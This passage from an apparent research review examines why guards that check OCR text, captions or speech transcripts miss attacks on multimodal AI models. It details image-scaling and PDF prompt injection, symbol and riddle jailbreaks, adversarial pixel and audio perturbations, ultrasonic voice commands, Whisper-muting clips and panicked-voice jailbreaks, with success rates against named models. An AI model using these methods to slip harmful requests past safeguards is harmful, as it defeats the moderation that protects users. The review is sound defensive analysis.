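The obvious remedy is to run the guard last, so that it checks exactly the data the model will receive. For a picture, that means the pixels left after all resizing and cropping. For a PDF, it means the extracted text, the page images or both, depending on what the service passes on. A guard placed there would have received the hidden words in Trail of Bits' pictures and the word "FRAUD" in the split-view PDF.

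Only the company that runs the model can be sure of doing this. A customer who buys a guard from one company and a model from another usually can't see the final input, because the last steps happen inside the model provider's service. The customer can shrink pictures to a size the service won't resize, then check that version before sending it. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads and not shrinking them at all.

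For PDFs, a customer can use test files to find out how a service extracts text. Liu and Ming needed only a four-page file to tell all 16 programs in their study apart, though they caution that the same test gives weaker evidence on a commercial service. The results may also go out of date. The number of methods that worked through OpenAI's programming interface fell from 21 with GPT-5.4 to 18 with GPT-5.5. To avoid relying on such tests, a customer could extract the text, check it and send the model only that text, but the model would then not receive the charts or layout.

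Even a guard that receives the right input can misread or misclassify it, as PromptGuard did with most of the hidden instructions in the CrackedPDFs test.

Checking only the final input also misses useful evidence. Many of the false claims in Liu and Ming's files would look harmless to any classifier, because a sentence with a different review code or fact has nothing wrong with it. The only sign of an attack is that the page shows something else, so a guard has to compare the model's version with the one a person sees, as ScaleGuard does for pictures. The comparison needs some tolerance, since many legitimate PDFs have columns in an odd order or fonts that extract badly.

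Trail of Bits recommends showing the user a preview of the final version whenever a service transforms an upload, which would help in some cases. But few people would read the extracted text of a 120-page contract, and an agent may take dozens of screenshots with nobody watching. Trail of Bits therefore puts more weight on limiting what a successful attack can do, by requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action. In the Gemini CLI attack, a confirmation request would have let the user stop the email even though no one had noticed the hidden words.

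## What can an image convey that neither OCR nor a caption records?

A guard can receive the same file as the target model, run OCR on it without error, and still miss what the image means. Sometimes the meaning is something anyone can see, but it isn't in the words. In other cases, the signal is a change to the pixels too small for people to notice.

### Harmless words on a harmless picture

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the first case with the sentence "love the way you smell today". That sentence and a photograph of a skunk are each harmless, but together they make an insult.

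The Facebook researchers built a test set of 10,000 memes around such combinations. For many of the hateful memes, annotators made a harmless version by changing only the picture or only the text. In the skunk example, they could replace the skunk with roses. A classifier that uses only the text gives both versions the same label, so it gets one wrong.

The test supplied the exact text of each meme, so the text-only score shows what a classifier of that period could do with perfect OCR. Guessing would score 50%, because half of the test memes were hateful.

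| Who or what judged the memes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best model given only the picture | 52.7% |
| Model given only the text | 62.8% |
| Best model given both | 69.5% |
| Trained annotators | 84.7% |

In a competition later that year, Velioglu and Rose took third place with a combination of several models, and reported 76.5% in *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020). The competition used different test memes, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with those in the table.

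These scores are out of date, and they don't measure how much hate OCR misses in ordinary traffic. The annotators removed memes with slurs because the text alone shows that those are hateful, and 40% of the test memes were hateful only when the image and text were combined. A text filter would probably do better on a random sample of hateful memes.

A guard that runs both OCR and a caption model may also do better than the text-only score suggests. If OCR extracts a sentence about a pleasant smell and the caption mentions a skunk, a reader of both can recognise the insult. A capable text classifier could catch it if it received the two together, but not if it scored them separately.

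A model that receives both the image and the text can still misjudge the combination. *VLSU*, a benchmark presented at ICLR 2026, tested such models. In 34% of their wrong verdicts on a combination, they had judged the image and the text each correctly on its own. Rewording the instructions mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. It could cut Gemini 1.5's over-blocking of borderline content from 62.4% to 10.4%, but the model's refusal rate on unsafe content then fell from 90.8% to 53.9%.

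### Symbols, substitutes and riddles

An attacker can put the harmful part of a request outside the words. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of doing this in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, using harmful requests from HarmBench. In three, the typed message had placeholders instead of the revealing words, and the model had to work out the missing concepts from images. In the fourth, symbols spelled out the whole request.

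| Attack | What the images show | What OCR would probably return | What a caption would probably mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | A row of symbols and a key that gives a word for each | The words in the key, out of order and mixed with decoys | Coloured shapes |
| Replaced object | A scene with a harmless object in place of a dangerous one | Nothing | The harmless object and its surroundings |
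| Replaced word | A book cover or poster with its telling word replaced | The replacement word | A book cover or poster |
| Riddle | Pictures that form an analogy, with the concept as its answer | Little or nothing | Several unrelated harmless things |

The last two columns are inferences, because the study's success rates measure the models' own refusals. A text filter might catch some of the symbol attacks, since the key contains the words of the request and one of them alone may trigger the filter. The other three attacks contain much less that it could detect.

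For comparison, Azulay and colleagues made a text-only version of each attack, such as a cipher with nonsense words in place of symbols. The table gives the success rate for the text version first and the image version second. The researchers tried most attacks up to five times on each model and counted one harmful answer as a success.

| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B |
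|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 10.7% / 40.9% | 5.7% / 8.2% | 89.3% / 97.5% | 15.1% / 14.5% | 86.8% / 86.2% |
| Replaced object | 8.1% / 4.1% | 16.9% / 11.5% | 58.8% / 52.0% | 19.0% / 45.6% | 29.5% / 35.6% |
| Replaced word | 8.1% / 12.9% | 16.9% / 14.4% | 58.8% / 32.8% | 19.0% / 48.6% | 29.5% / 51.5% |
| Riddle | 39.6% / 13.8% | 24.5% / 13.2% | 67.9% / 52.2% | – / 6.3% | 51.6% / 29.6% |

The result for symbols on Claude Haiku 4.5 is the most striking, but images were not generally more effective than text. The riddles worked better as text on every model that received both versions. Attackers also did not always need to avoid legible words. FigStep, whose printed words OCR can read, succeeded 45.9% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, slightly more often than the symbols. Against Gemini 3 Flash, it succeeded only 10.1% of the time, compared with 97.5% for the symbols.

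The visual riddles failed more often than the text versions, mainly because the models misunderstood them. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of misunderstood riddles rose from 25.0% in text to 60.0% in images. Azulay and colleagues warn that models may become more vulnerable as they get better at visual reasoning, so today's low success rate for visual riddles is weak evidence of safety.

The study also looked inside two Qwen3-VL models. After the researchers replaced a dangerous object with a harmless one, words for the dangerous object still ranked high in the later layers of one model, and the activity associated with refusal nearly disappeared in the other. This preliminary evidence suggests that a model can infer the hidden concept from the surroundings without treating the request as harmful.

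A model may pick up words that it can't transcribe. In *Seeing the Threat*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, to read a FigStep image, but it couldn't do so accurately. They then looked up the words in the model's vocabulary that were closest to the vectors for the image. These included "method", "illegal" and "organ", which all related to the printed request. A guard that relied on the target model's transcript could therefore miss words that were influencing the answer.

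Checking the reply avoids the extraction problem because the reply is already text. Azulay and colleagues ran a small text classifier on the replies to the symbol attack, and it flagged most of the harmful ones and few of the refusals. According to the conference's lay summary of *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, such a classifier catches the vast majority of these attacks. But the classifier can't help when the harm comes from an agent's actions, such as sending a file, rather than from what it writes.

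### When words are easier to judge than pictures

Converting an image to text can sometimes improve a verdict. Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, collected 1,567 images of 75 unsafe concepts, such as assault and sexual harassment. They first tested whether eight vision-language models could recognise the concept in each image by choosing from four options. Five of the models chose correctly 90% to 97% of the time. These figures exclude responses in which a model chose no option, often because it refused to answer, which made up a third of all responses.

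The researchers then asked whether each image would be safe in a general setting, such as on social media. The models judged 14% to 70% of the images unsafe, but 81% to 95% of the concepts when the question named them in words instead of showing them. One version of LLaVA recognised 93% of the concepts in the images but judged only 37% of the images unsafe. When the concepts were named in words, it judged 94.5% of them unsafe. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* found the same separation between seeing a hazard and judging it.

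A caption that named the concept might therefore have helped these models. But the researchers supplied the right concept in every text question, so the questions worked like perfect captions. A real caption model has to detect the concept and include it in the caption. In one cyberbullying image containing the words "You Loser", LLaVA overlooked the words and focused on the person and the laptop. A caption with the same focus would have omitted the insult, although OCR would probably have recovered it.

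Naming a concept can also cause false alarms. Qu and colleagues tested three of the models on acceptable uses of the same material, such as an extremist symbol in a historical documentary. LLaVA accepted 26.2% of these uses when given the image and only 6.5% when given the name of the concept. The other two models accepted between 33% and 40% either way.

The eight models are old, and the best of them was GPT-4V. According to *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), newer vision-language models may still overlook visual content that matters for safety or read too much into sensitive content.

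### The same posts with three sets of captions

How much a caption-based guard catches depends on the caption model. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested this with Jev, a text-only model that returns a choice or a probability instead of a written answer. They gave Jev the text of about 3,700 posts from the social network Bluesky, about 1,100 of them unsafe, with a neutral description of each post's pictures or other media. They repeated the test with descriptions from three small vision-language models.

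| Caption model | Unsafe posts caught | Alarms that were correct | Unsafe posts caught with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 72.6% | 73.7% | 82.4% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 72.9% | 73.5% | 84.0% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 82.1% | 75.8% | 86.9% |

Switching from Qwen's captions to MiniCPM's reduced the number of missed unsafe posts from about 300 to about 200, and a slightly larger share of the flagged posts were unsafe. The classifier and the question stayed the same, and the three sets of posts were nearly identical, so Qwen's captions probably left out details that mattered.

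Lost detail doesn't account for all the misses. In the last column, Jev also received five similar posts with moderators' decisions on them. It then caught more unsafe posts with every caption model, even though the captions of the posts under review were the same. So in at least some of the earlier misses, Jev already had the information but misjudged it.

The experiment shows that a company can't assess a caption-based guard by testing the classifier alone, because a different caption model can change the miss rate by a third. It doesn't measure how much even the best captions lose, because the classifier, Jev, accepts only text and can't be run on the images themselves for comparison.

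### Changes too small to see

A photograph can also influence a model without showing anything unusual to a person. To make an adversarial perturbation, the attacker starts with an image *x* and adds a change *d*:

altered image = *x* + *d*, where no value in *d* is larger than *e* in either direction

The attacker chooses *d* within that limit to make a target output as probable as possible, such as the opening of a harmful answer or a description of a different scene. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of limit. If *e* is 8/255, each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

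An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can calculate the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each colour value to make the target output more probable. The attack program changes every value slightly in that direction, cuts back any change larger than *e*, and repeats these steps, often hundreds of times.

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose, as a simplification, that moving each value by the permitted amount adds 0.0001 to the model's score for the target output. Moving all of them would add about 15, which could easily make an improbable output the most probable one.

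If an attacker alters a photograph of a beach in this way, OCR returns an empty string because the changes don't form letters. A caption model may well describe an ordinary beach, since the attacker calculated the changes for a different network. A text classifier that checks these two outputs would then find no grounds to block the upload.

Researchers demonstrated attacks of this kind on vision-language models in 2023. Ren and colleagues summarise two of the studies. Carlini and colleagues showed that small pixel changes could make models produce unsafe text, and that the models were more vulnerable to altered images than language models were to altered text. Qi and colleagues made a single image that could get a model to answer many different harmful requests. *Image Hijacks*, by Bailey and colleagues, extended the method from jailbreaks to other ways of controlling a model's behaviour.

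Perturbed images work much less reliably on a model the attacker didn't compute them for. Ren and colleagues tried an existing set of such images on four open models, which answered without any refusal in only 2% to 19% of cases. With FigStep images, which contain legible words, the range was 4% to 60%, and the attack was more effective than the perturbed images on three of the four models.

### Attacks on models with secret weights

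OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their leading models, so outsiders can't calculate gradients for them. An outsider can instead make a perturbation using open models and hope it also works on a closed one, which researchers call transfer. Researchers disagree about transfer less than their headline figures suggest, because they have tested two different things.

The most thorough evidence on jailbreaks shows that optimised images transfer poorly between models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked and tested more than 40 open models. Their optimised images always jailbroke the models they had attacked, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared an image encoder or language model with the attacked model. An image optimised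 against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

In tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, an image made to attack one model worked on others only when the models were almost identical. They tried one such image on three models that had the same starting point as the attacked model but were trained on additional data. Another AI model scored how harmful and useful the answers were. The image raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on those three models, and to about 87.5% on the attacked model. When the researchers made an image by attacking eight close relatives of a target model at once, it usually worked almost as well on the target as a direct attack, but it failed completely if the target had gone through an extra training stage.

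These exceptions matter to a company that builds its product by training a public model a little further, because an attacker can download the public version, and an image that jailbreaks it may also work on the product. A company with a closed model has more protection, although Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they don't claim transferable jailbreaks are impossible. They report that in earlier work, Qi and colleagues' images made other models' output more toxic without fully jailbreaking them, and Bailey and colleagues failed to get transfer from a pair of models. Transferred attacks also failed in the Repeat-After-Me tests, which are part of the research on reading text out first.

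Attacks that change what a model sees transfer much better. Nie and colleagues altered images so that models would describe a different scene, such as a market. They computed the changes on three versions of CLIP and never queried the target models. Across ten commercial models, the attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, with rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. Giving the models more time to reason was not a reliable defence and sometimes made the attack more effective.

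*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports an attack that was also made without querying the target models. A program covers different parts of a picture, records how an open model's description changes, and concentrates the perturbation on the parts that matter most. The best reported success rate on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 93%, where success again meant that the model described the wrong scene.

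Newer models resist some of the older attacks. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) cites the M-Attack study, whose title gives a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. M-Attack averaged only 36.2% on the ten newer models in Nie and colleagues' comparison. Part of the drop may come from the set-up, since Nie and colleagues ran the attack with their own three CLIP models.

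*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also found that small GPT-5 models resisted transferred attacks better than small GPT-4.1 models. It used a different test, in which the researchers altered both an image and its text and asked the model whether the two matched. Together, these results suggest that developers have weakened particular attacks but that stronger ones have replaced them.

The two kinds of attack probably transfer differently because models are more alike in how they process images than in how they behave. Nie and colleagues compared the internal patterns of CLIP with those of two open vision-language models and found strong similarities in the later layers of the image encoders. A change that makes a beach look like a market to CLIP can therefore have the same effect on another model. A jailbreak also has to overcome the language model's refusal training, which may differ much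 more between models. Balakrishnan and Mendapara's perturbations, which made degraded text legible to commercial models, fit this explanation because they mainly changed what the models could read.

For a caption-based guard, the more immediate danger is a harmful picture that the caption model describes as harmless. Nie and colleagues report that their attack got unsafe images past content moderation. Many caption models are small and open, like the three Mazzoni and Failla tested, so an attacker who knows which one a guard uses can calculate the perturbation directly.

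The danger is greatest for pictures posted to a platform, where people still see the harmful original because the perturbation is too small to affect them. When the guard protects a target model, the attack fails if the perturbation also makes that model see the harmless scene.

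## What can a model hear that a transcript does not record?

A guard for speech usually depends on a speech recogniser, as OpenAI's language filter for GPT-4o did in 2024. Attacks on speech recognisers are older than audio-language models. Early attacks made a voice assistant carry out a command that its owner had not noticed, so the mismatch was between a machine and a person. With a transcript-based guard, there can also be a mismatch between the recogniser's transcript and what the target model picks up from the audio.

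### Commands that people don't notice

A speech recogniser uses only part of the sound it receives. It typically cuts a recording into frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each frame to a few numbers that describe its main frequencies. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) reduced spoken commands to roughly those numbers, then rebuilt a sound from them with added noise. The result lacked much of what people rely on to understand speech.

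They played the commands to two phones about three metres away, in a conference room with background noise, and paid online workers to transcribe them. The table shows how often the phones and the workers got the commands right.

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, distorted | People, normal | People, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
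| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The attack worked best on "OK Google". Phones recognised the distorted command as well as the normal one, but most people did not recognise it. People understood "Call 911" better in the distorted version than in the normal one, though the researchers had thought the distorted one unintelligible.

A stronger version of the attack used full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. Sphinx recognised a command in 82 of 100 plays from half a metre away, while only 1 of 377 human transcripts had the right meaning. When the researchers put such a command between two ordinary spoken sentences, only 24% of the workers tried to transcribe it, so most probably took it for noise. That command took 32 hours to compute, though an attacker could reuse it on the same loudspeaker.

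#### How ultrasound becomes speech

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) made commands inaudible by sending them as ultrasound above 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing. The attack works even though phones filter out such frequencies, because the microphone distorts the sound before it reaches the filter.

The output of a perfect microphone would be proportional to the incoming sound, *s*. A real microphone adds a small term that depends on the square of the sound:

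output = *A* × *s* + *B* × *s*²

The attacker's loudspeaker emits a steady ultrasonic tone, called the carrier, whose strength rises and falls with the speech signal, *m*:

*s* = (1 + *m*) × carrier

Squaring this gives *s*² = (1 + *m*)² × carrier². The squared carrier averages one half, so the slowly changing part of *s*² is (1 + 2*m* + *m*²) / 2. This part contains the original speech, *m*, at audible frequencies. The filter then removes the ultrasound and leaves the speech.

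For example, a 2 kHz tone on a 20 kHz carrier reaches the microphone as frequencies of 18, 20 and 22 kHz. The squared term produces the differences between them, including 22 − 20 = 2 kHz. Zhang and colleagues found this 2 kHz tone in the output of both types of microphone they tested.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on seven speech recognition systems and 16 kinds of device. Their silent commands started a FaceTime call on an iPhone, switched a phone to airplane mode and interfered with the navigation system of an Audi. The attack's range was at most about 175 cm, according to the survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023). Song and Mittal's *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports an attack that always worked on an Android phone at 3 metres and worked 80% of the time on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. An array of ultrasonic speakers later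 reached voice assistants up to 7.6 metres away, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019).

A microphone recovers the speech from an ultrasonic command before any software receives the recording, so a recogniser and an audio-language model would both get the command. Ultrasound therefore doesn't in itself create a reading gap between a guard and a target model. But a text classifier would find nothing wrong with "turn on airplane mode", because the words are harmless and the only problem is who sent them. The sound contains evidence of that problem, which a guard discards if it keeps only the transcript. Zhang and colleagues showed that software could detect their attack by classifying the recorded audio, and Carlini and colleagues reported 99.8% accuracy for a detector of their distorted commands.

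### Recordings that transcribe as something else

An attacker can also alter an ordinary recording to change what a speech recogniser writes. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) computed adversarial perturbations for DeepSpeech, an open recogniser, much as others compute them for images. They chose ten wrong sentences for each of 100 recordings, and DeepSpeech returned exactly the chosen sentence every time.

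On average, the added sound was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about 3% as high. The researchers compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. The method could also make the model transcribe classical music as a sentence, or speech as nothing. Producing an empty transcript was easier than producing a chosen sentence, and the added sound's peak only had to be about 0.5% as high as the recording's.

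The attack required complete knowledge of the recogniser and about an hour of computing for a single recording, or a few minutes per recording in a batch of ten. It failed when the researchers played the recordings aloud. Faint random noise could also undo it, although louder perturbations survived added noise or MP3 compression.

This attack can get a harmful request past a guard that checks only the transcript. The attacker speaks the request and alters the recording so that the speech recogniser transcribes it as a harmless sentence. The guard approves the transcript, and the audio-language model receives the altered recording. As with OCR, the attack works best if the alteration has little effect on the audio-language model. Carlini and Wagner did not test whether such alterations transfer between models.

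### Silencing the recogniser

Computing a new change for every recording would slow an attacker down. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) avoided this with one short clip that works on almost any speech. They targeted Whisper, OpenAI's widely used family of open speech recognisers.

Whisper produces a transcript piece by piece and stops when it predicts an end marker. Researchers computed a 0.64-second audio clip that makes the end marker the most likely first output. When they added the clip to the start of a recording, Whisper stopped without transcribing a word. The clip is quieter than normal speech and probably sounds like static.

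The researchers computed a separate clip for each of eight versions of Whisper and tested each clip on recordings that had not been used to compute it. Depending on the version, between 97.8% and 99.7% of the recordings produced an empty transcript. A random clip of the same length had no effect. On talks, television programmes and volunteers' recordings, the clips still produced empty transcripts at least 92% of the time. They failed mostly on long recordings, and even then the transcripts were missing many words. For the medium-sized multilingual version, the average transcript in these cases shrank from 43 words to 25.

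Raina and colleagues warn that the clip could get harmful speech past moderation, but they tested only the recogniser, without a guard or audio-language model. They altered files instead of playing the clip aloud, and they needed access to Whisper's internals. They expect a clip made for one version of Whisper to fail on another unless the attacker computes it for several at once. They did not test the largest version.

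Another of their results bears on whether a target model would still understand the speech. Whisper can also translate speech into English, and the clips were much less effective at stopping the larger versions from doing so. The clip that stopped the medium multilingual version from transcribing 97.8% of English recordings blocked translation for only 10.5% of French ones. The language changed as well as the task, so the task alone may not explain the difference, but the result suggests that a clip can stop one kind of output and leave the speech usable for another.

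A guard can defend against this attack fairly simply. If a recording clearly contains a voice but its transcript is empty, the guard could block the recording or send it to a second recogniser. Raina and colleagues mention using several different recognisers, but point out that this multiplies the cost and that few services do it. An attack that produced a harmless sentence instead of an empty transcript would be harder to detect.

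### Noise, accents and overlapping voices

A recogniser and an audio-language model may also respond differently to ordinary variation in speech. A strong accent, for example, might make the recogniser mistranscribe the one word that reveals a request as harmful, while the target model interprets it correctly. Noise often makes speech harder for both to process.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, a May 2026 survey by Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, collects studies in which such variation weakened models' safety training. Some accents made one family of models noticeably less safe, and synthetic non-native accents led to more successful jailbreaks than native ones. Echo, compression, background music and changes of pitch or speed have also affected what models refuse. These findings concern the target model's behaviour and provide little evidence of what a speech recogniser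 would have transcribed.

A recogniser may also merge the speakers in a conversation into one text, or miss one of them when two people talk at once. The survey describes an attack from *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Mitigation with SALMONN-Guard* (2025) that puts a harmful request into a conversation among several speakers. It reports that the attack works on both open and closed models.

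Feng and colleagues also ran their own tests on ten open audio-language models, using 100 harmful requests in synthetic speech. Some attacks changed the wording, for example by presenting the request as a role-play or placing it among unrelated harmless tasks. Two others changed the sound. One varied the speaker's language, accent, emotion, age, sex and speed, and the other applied effects such as noise and echo to the finished recording. Each of these two attacks made 20 versions of a request and counted as successful if any of them worked.

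They repeated the tests with two defences: VoiceShield, a harmful-speech classifier built on Whisper, and a prompt that told the model to be careful. The table gives the average attack success rate, and its last row gives the share of harmless requests refused.

| Form of the request | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Openly worded jailbreak | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
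| Role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Mixed with harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Search over voices and languages | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Search over sound effects | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the openly worded jailbreaks but almost none of the successful searches over voices and languages. Feng and colleagues conclude that guards of this kind don't cover enough of the variety in speech. But language may explain much of the failure, since only 283 of the 2,000 recordings in that search were in English. The 20 attempts also matter, because VoiceShield already missed most of the plain requests that succeeded, and each new attempt gave the attacker another chance to get past it.

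The searches over sound effects kept the words and the language the same, so they are closer to a test of noise and speed alone. VoiceShield stopped only about 15% of the successful attacks. But it is a single classifier built on Whisper, not a recogniser followed by a separate text filter, so its results may not apply to transcript-based guards.

The defensive prompt was more effective against both searches, but it led to the refusal of nearly half of the harmless requests. The survey also describes defences that add random noise to the sound to disrupt computed perturbations, adjust the model's internal activity towards refusal, or train the model on attacks. Feng and colleagues consider most current defences adaptations of methods for text or images, and recommend checking the transcript, the voice and signs of tampering together.

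### The same words in a panicked voice

An ordinary transcript doesn't record tone. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (July 2026), Qian and Li measured the effect of tone on an audio-language model by keeping the words of each request fixed and changing only the delivery.

Researchers started with 100 harmful requests from standard test sets and used speech software to read each one aloud in six ways. A quality check removed five requests, three of them because a transcript did not match the intended words closely enough. The researchers gave Qwen2-Audio, an open audio-language model, the recordings of the remaining 95 as digital files. Three automated judges decided by majority vote whether each reply was harmful.

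| Delivery | Harmful replies, of 95 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 4.2% |
| Panicked | 38 | 40.0% |
| Angry | 35 | 36.8% |
| Fast | 32 | 33.7% |
| Commanding | 29 | 30.5% |
| Whispered | 28 | 29.5% |
| At least one of the six | 44 | 46.3% |

Each of the first six rows is based on one attempt per request, so comparing 4 with 38 is fair. The commanding version used a different, male voice, so its result may reflect the speaker as well as the tone. The other five used one synthetic voice, and together they succeeded on 40 requests. Still, a panicked voice differs from a neutral one in pitch, speed and loudness pattern at once, and the study can't show which of these mattered.

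Emotional wording had much less effect than an emotional voice. When Qian and Li used urgent or angry wording in a flat voice, 11 of the 95 requests succeeded. With neutral wording in emotional voices, 44 did. Using both raised the number only to 48. The 44 equals the total for all six deliveries, so the emotional voices may have had more attempts than the flat one.

GPT-4o was much less affected. At least one of the six deliveries succeeded on 15 of the 95 requests (15.8%), compared with 2.1% for a single neutral attempt. Some of that difference comes from having six tries. If a neutral attempt succeeds 2.1% of the time on average, at least one of six independent neutral attempts could succeed on up to about 12% of the requests (1 − 0.979⁶). The GPT-4o result is therefore weak evidence that tone matters, though the Qwen2-Audio result is strong evidence.

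The effect doesn't seem to be limited to synthetic speech. Three people each recorded 20 of the requests in a panicked voice and again in a commanding voice. Of the 60 recordings in each voice, 25 of the panicked ones and 19 of the commanding ones drew a harmful reply. Qian and Li report no neutral recordings by the same people for comparison, and they don't name the model next to these results. The recordings also share speakers and prompts, so they provide less evidence than 60 independent tests of each voice would.

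One possible reason panic weakens refusals is that emotional speech is rare in the recordings that developers use for safety training. The model may also treat distress as a sign that someone needs urgent help, which would fit the high success rate on self-harm requests (10 of 15, against 4 of 14 for hate speech). Inside Qwen2-Audio, the activity associated with refusal was weaker for panicked speech than for neutral speech. Qian and Li call this part of the study exploratory, but it does show that tone can affect a model even if, as *Heard but Not Heeded* found, the model often fails to use such cues well.

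#### What this means for a transcript-based guard

The requests in this study were openly harmful in every version, and their transcripts were nearly identical. A guard that reads only the transcript would judge almost the same text whether the speaker was calm or panicked, and a good text classifier would block most of it. The speaker's tone made the model more likely to comply, but it would not make the guard more likely to miss the request. The danger is greatest when the guard is already likely to miss the wording, because a panicked voice may then keep the model from refusing as well.

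Qian and Li tested a pilot defence that combined a check of the words, a detector of unusual delivery and a check of the model's response, but they did not test an ordinary transcript-based guard. The strongest version reduced the attack success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 46.3% to 3.2%, and wrongly refused 2.0% of 500 harmless emotional recordings. Removing the check of the words raised the attack success rate more than removing any other part. The rate rose into the low teens when attackers adapted to the defence. Qian and Li report these results only as percentages, and one version of the defence used a classifier that also served as a judge.

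In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with other styles, including authoritative and soothing voices. They took a known jailbreak that hides a request in a story and compared the typed version with the most successful of five spoken styles. On one set of requests, the attack success rate was higher with speech than with text on GPT-4o Realtime (66.7% compared with 40.0%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (88.3% compared with 84.0%), but lower on Qwen2.5-Omni (70.3% compared with 76.7%).

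This comparison doesn't isolate tone, because it also switches from text to speech and picks the best style afterwards. The headline rate of 98.26% on Gemini comes from combining the speaking styles with another attack, which refines its prompts over 30 rounds and already succeeded 89.61% of the time with a standard synthetic voice. Like Qian and Li's main experiment, these tests measured the models' own refusals, with no separate guard.

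### Sounds with no words

Sometimes the harm itself is missing from the transcript. To find such cases, Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, collected the safety rules of more than 20 audio platforms, including podcast, conferencing and live-streaming services. Many of the rules depend on something other than words:

- A recording may contain gunfire, screams of distress or sexual sounds with no speech at all.
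- The voice may imitate a public figure. If it reads out false news, the transcript keeps the news but loses the impersonation.
- The speaker may be a child. Sexual content in a child's voice breaks stricter rules than the same words from an adult.

A speech recogniser would probably return an empty or meaningless transcript for a recording of gunfire. For the other two recordings, it could transcribe every word correctly and still omit the fact that determines how serious the recording is, so a more accurate recogniser would not help.

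Kang and colleagues built a test set of more than 10,000 labelled recordings in 17 languages to cover these risks. They kept an unsafe recording only if ordinary moderation of its transcript did not flag it. The set therefore contains many examples of what such moderation misses, but it can't show how often that happens in normal traffic.

In many of those misses, the evidence of harmful content was probably in the transcript, and the ordinary moderation misclassified it. Kang and colleagues trained their own text classifier on the platforms' rules, and it correctly classified the content of the transcripts for 93.6% of the recordings in the main speech set. But no text classifier can identify the speaker as a child from those transcripts, so their guard also has a detector that uses the audio.

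The loss matters most on a platform, where people hear the scream or the imitated voice themselves.

### Files and sound played aloud

A user who attempts a jailbreak can often upload a digital file, so the sound reaches the service unchanged. Someone who wants to control another person's voice assistant usually has to play the sound near its microphone, and the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all alter the sound.

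Playing a sound through a loudspeaker can ruin a computed attack. Carlini and colleagues' commands for Sphinx at first worked only when given to it directly as files, partly because they contained spikes too sharp for a loudspeaker to reproduce. The researchers had to play and re-record the sound repeatedly while computing it. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) reports that CommanderSong, a method for altering existing recordings, works in practice through the air, but only with music clips.

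Tone may survive playback better, because an attacker doesn't need precise control of the waveform to sound panicked. Qian and Li played some of their recordings from a smartphone one metre away in a quiet room. They report that the attack still worked, but less often than with files, and they give no counts.

The table shows how the main studies delivered the sound and what they tested.

| Study | Delivery | What the study tested |
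|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Loudspeaker | Recognisers and human listeners |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ultrasonic loudspeaker | Voice assistants |
| Carlini and Wagner | Files | A recogniser |
| Raina and colleagues | Files | Recognisers |
| Feng and colleagues | Files | Models' replies, with and without VoiceShield or a defensive prompt |
| Qian and Li | Files, with a small playback test | Models' replies, plus a pilot defence that checks words and delivery |
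| Yu and colleagues | Files | Models' replies |
| Kang and colleagues | Files | Guards alone, including a text classifier for transcripts |

None of these eight studies put a plain transcript-based guard in front of an audio-language model and counted the harmful replies. The attacks on speech recognisers show that the transcript a guard reads can be wrong, and the tests of models' replies show that a change of voice can weaken a refusal. To measure the reading gap directly, a study would have to keep the transcript of each recording, the guard's verdict on that transcript and the target model's reply to the sound.

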